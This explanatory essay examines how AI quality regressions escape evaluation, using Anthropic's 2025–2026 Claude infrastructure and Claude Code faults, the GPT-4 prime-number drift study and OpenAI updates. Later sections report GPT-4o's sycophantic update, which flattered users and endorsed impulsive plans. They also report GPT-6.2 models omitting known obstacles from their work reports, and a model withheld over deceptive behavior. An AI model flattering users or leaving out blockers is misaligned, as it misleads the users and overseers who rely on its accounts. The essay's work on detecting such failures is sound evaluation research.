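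The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice from Anthropic that a faulty upgrade had lowered Opus 4.1's quality for 56.5 hours, until August 28. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was probably the same fault. Anthropic undid the upgrade for Opus 4.1 on August 28, but Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output until September 2.

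The third fault could make the model miss the best next word. It developed in three steps:

1. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so parts of the program could disagree about which token was the most probable. That token then sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround.
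3. The workaround had also been hiding an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The error affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With some model setups and some batch sizes, this method occasionally picked entirely the wrong ones.

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The company then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which no longer slowed the model much.

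Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A response that goes wrong in the middle and then corrects itself gets full marks on a test that grades only the final answer. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a load balancing change made that day.

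### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, not in the model. Anthropic found that its API, which gives developers direct access to the model, was unaffected, so daily probe questions sent through the API would not have detected the faults.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits at medium effort, so Anthropic knew about the decline in advance and accepted it. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed with the default, and on April 7 it restored high effort.

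The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a programming error, it deleted that reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model continued to edit files and run commands with less and less record of why it was doing so, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

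This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' own use of the product. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour cannot trigger it. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

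The lost reasoning also had a side effect that ordinary software monitoring can measure. After each deletion, the servers could not reuse stored work from the previous turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A sudden rise in the computation used by resumed sessions might have exposed the fault without anyone having to grade answers.

The third change came on April 16, when Anthropic instructed the model to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

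Anthropic does not state how many evaluations it ran, how many questions they contained, or whether 3% means percentage points. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when both models drop on the same evaluation, but the two results are not independent because both models faced the same tasks. If the drop was 3 percentage points, a paired test with several hundred questions could usually have detected it, so the choice of evaluations probably mattered more than their size.

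According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, an outside investigator, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the model's requests to read a file, run a command and so on). She found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited toward editing first. Measuring this shift doesn't require grading results against reference answers, but the shift could also come from people bringing different tasks in different months. Anthropic's report does not verify all of her claims.

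### From the start of each fault to its fix

The table shows the number of days from the start of each fault to its fix. Where Anthropic fixed a fault on different days in different models, the table gives both numbers.

| Fault | Start | First signal | Fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | User complaints in early August | September 4 | 30 |
| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | Not stated | August 28 (Opus 4.1), September 2 (Sonnet 4) | 3 and 8 |
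| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26, 2025 | Problems in Haiku 3.5, date not stated | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 9–10 and 17–18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | User complaints soon afterward | April 7 | 34 |
| Lost reasoning history | March 26, 2026 | User complaints, date not stated | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limits | April 16, 2026 | Wider evaluations, date not stated | April 20 | 4 |

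Some users waited longer for a fix than the table suggests. The corrected routing did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud service until September 16, 42 days after the fault began, and it had not fully reached Amazon's service when Anthropic published its report. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, also shows how hard it was to tell when the faults had ended. On September 9, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two faults. Three days later, after users reported problems with Opus 3, it found that one of the faults had also affected that model.

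User complaints were also a slow signal. Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback in both August 2025 and March 2026. Some early complaints may have been unrelated to the faults, and Willison notes that complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded. But complaints had the advantage of broad coverage, because users collectively tried every platform, resumed old sessions and ran the exact version on sale. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and have more staff use the public version of Claude Code.

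### How a rare fault disappears in an average

A fault that lowers accuracy by d points on a fraction f of requests lowers average accuracy by f × d points. Anthropic did not publish how much accuracy fell on misrouted requests. If it fell by 20 points, the fault lowered Sonnet 4's average by 0.16 points when it affected 0.8% of requests and by 3.2 points when it affected 16%.

The larger of these two declines is much easier to detect. Suppose that 1.3% of answers flip between runs of an unchanged model, as Kübler and colleagues found when they reran theirs, and that the fault only turns right answers into wrong ones. A paired test with 80% power would then need about 35,000 questions to detect the 0.16-point decline and about 270 to detect the 3.2-point one.

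Even the larger decline might have escaped daily monitoring. With 200 fresh questions a day and a normal accuracy of 80%, a CUSUM rule with the usual settings takes about a week to detect a lasting 3.2-point drop. Anthropic deployed its fix six days after the load-balancing change, and the 16% share was for the worst hour, so the average over those days was lower.

Splitting the results by server would have made the fault much easier to find. The misrouted requests would have had 60% accuracy and the others 80%, and about 65 graded answers from each group are enough to detect that difference with 80% power. But the operator has to think of recording the server and comparing the groups before anyone suspects the routing. An operator who has kept only the scores can't split them by server afterward.

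The average is also a poor measure of what users experienced. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server at random, someone who sends 100 requests has a 55% chance of at least one bad response. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so fewer people were affected, but those people could experience the full 20-point drop throughout a conversation.

### Which scores could have moved

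Anthropic did not report accuracy, consistency and calibration separately for any of these faults. The entries below are inferences from how each fault worked.

| Fault | Factual accuracy | Logical consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Probably lower on the misrouted requests | Unclear, because Anthropic did not describe the errors | More overconfidence if stated confidence stayed the same |
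| Corrupted output | Lower on code, little change on short factual answers | Little change, because a stray word asserts nothing | Token probabilities too high for the wrong tokens |
| Compiler fault | Lower where the right answer was the most probable token | Possibly lower | Unusually low probabilities for the chosen tokens |
| Lower reasoning effort | Lower on hard tasks | Could rise or fall | More overconfidence unless confidence fell too |
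| Lost reasoning history | Lower on long tasks, no change on single questions | Lower between turns | Hard to define for a coding session |
| Length limits | Lower on some coding tasks | Could seem better, because short replies contain fewer claims | Fewer caveats in the text |

A program can detect corrupted output by searching for Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. For this kind of fault, the check is much simpler than any of the three metrics and works better. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

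Token probabilities could have revealed the compiler fault. If the server calculated the probabilities correctly but then failed to select the most probable token, it would have chosen tokens with unusually low probabilities. An operator who logged the probability of each chosen token could have seen the average fall without knowing any correct answers. This check would not have worked for the corrupted output, where the probabilities were wrong.

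A consistency test seems best suited to detecting lost reasoning history. The evaluator could have the model choose a design, leave the session idle for more than an hour, and then check whether later edits still followed that design. Without the pause, the test would not have detected the fault.

The length limits could even have improved some scores, because a model that leaves out its most doubtful claims first raises its precision.

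### The test that contained only primes

Outside testers can also report a decline that comes partly from the test itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the original test, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 numbers as prime, and the June version 2.4%. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to a wide audience. After Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number was prime, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. The rows for primes and composites in the table below come from their counts of each kind of answer.

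| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The balanced test still showed a fall of 33 points. In that test, the March version identified 70.4% of composites correctly, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported that it called nearly all composites prime. The results probably differ because the composites were chosen differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of those have a prime factor below 30, and more than half are even, so the March version could have recognized many of them without being able to test a difficult number.

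A change in how GPT-4 responded to the prompt explains much of the rest. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, enough for only a yes or no. Asking for steps raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but only from 51.0% to 51.1% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behavior rather than a loss of capability. In an October 2023 talk (Narayanan and Kapoor 2023), they still saw no evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, only that it needed slightly different prompts. They are right that GPT-4 had not lost an ability to test for primes, since the March version could not do so either. But on this prompt and this mix of numbers, the June version still gave far more wrong answers, and a business with software built around the prompt would have had to rewrite it.

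The study's programming test raises the same issue. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, and the June version had begun to add text around its code. A person can delete the extra text in seconds, but a program that runs the reply directly will fail, so whether this counts as degradation depends on whether a person or a program is using the model.

### An update that its first users liked

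OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's tests on fixed sets of prompts had generally looked good, as had an A/B test in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

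By April 27, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, much less than most of Anthropic's faults. One reason may be that this update reached everyone and changed the tone of ordinary conversation, whereas a routing error affected one request in 125.

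The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. Anthropic, by contrast, found user feedback useful in the form of specific complaints.

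OpenAI did not report accuracy, consistency or calibration for this update, but ordinary tests of these properties would probably have missed the change. Standard factual questions don't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. Similarly, the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks but made many more errors elsewhere. An evaluator could test consistency in a way that detects sycophancy by asking the model whether a plan is sound, once as someone who favors it and once as someone who opposes it. If the model agrees both times, its answers contradict each other, and the evaluator can see this without a reference answer.

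### Omissions that OpenAI found before release

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026. In tests before the launch, the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model from September, to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the summary of OpenAI's findings reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the omitted obstacles in its section "Blocker Deception".

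An omission can leave the scores for accuracy, consistency and calibration unchanged. Suppose a user asks for an analysis of sales in twelve regions, and the file for one region is missing. The model replies, "Sales in the eleven regions I analyzed rose by 4%." The sentence is true and consistent, and the model can be rightly confident of it. But a manager who does not notice the word "eleven" will assume the figure covers the whole company. To measure such omissions, the evaluator has to deliberately put an obstacle in the task, such as a missing file, and check whether the final report mentions it.

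OpenAI released both models with added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. Two months earlier, it had reportedly withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards.

Early users of GPT-6.2 described problems that its benchmark scores did not reflect. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Astra set new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. But early testers complained that the models got stuck in loops, abandoned tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. One said that days of attempted improvements had left a software project performing worse. Others praised Astra for finding problems that other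 models had missed.

These complaints are weak evidence of a decline from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, so some reviewers may have tested a different version from the one on sale. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still reported mostly negative feedback on Astra ten days after the launch. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also conceded that the company had more to do to make the models pleasant to work with. But people who post about a new model are not a random sample of its users, and few of them run the same task on the old version. To show whether quality fell, an evaluator could give both versions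 the same long work assignments and grade whether each one finished and accurately reported what it had done.
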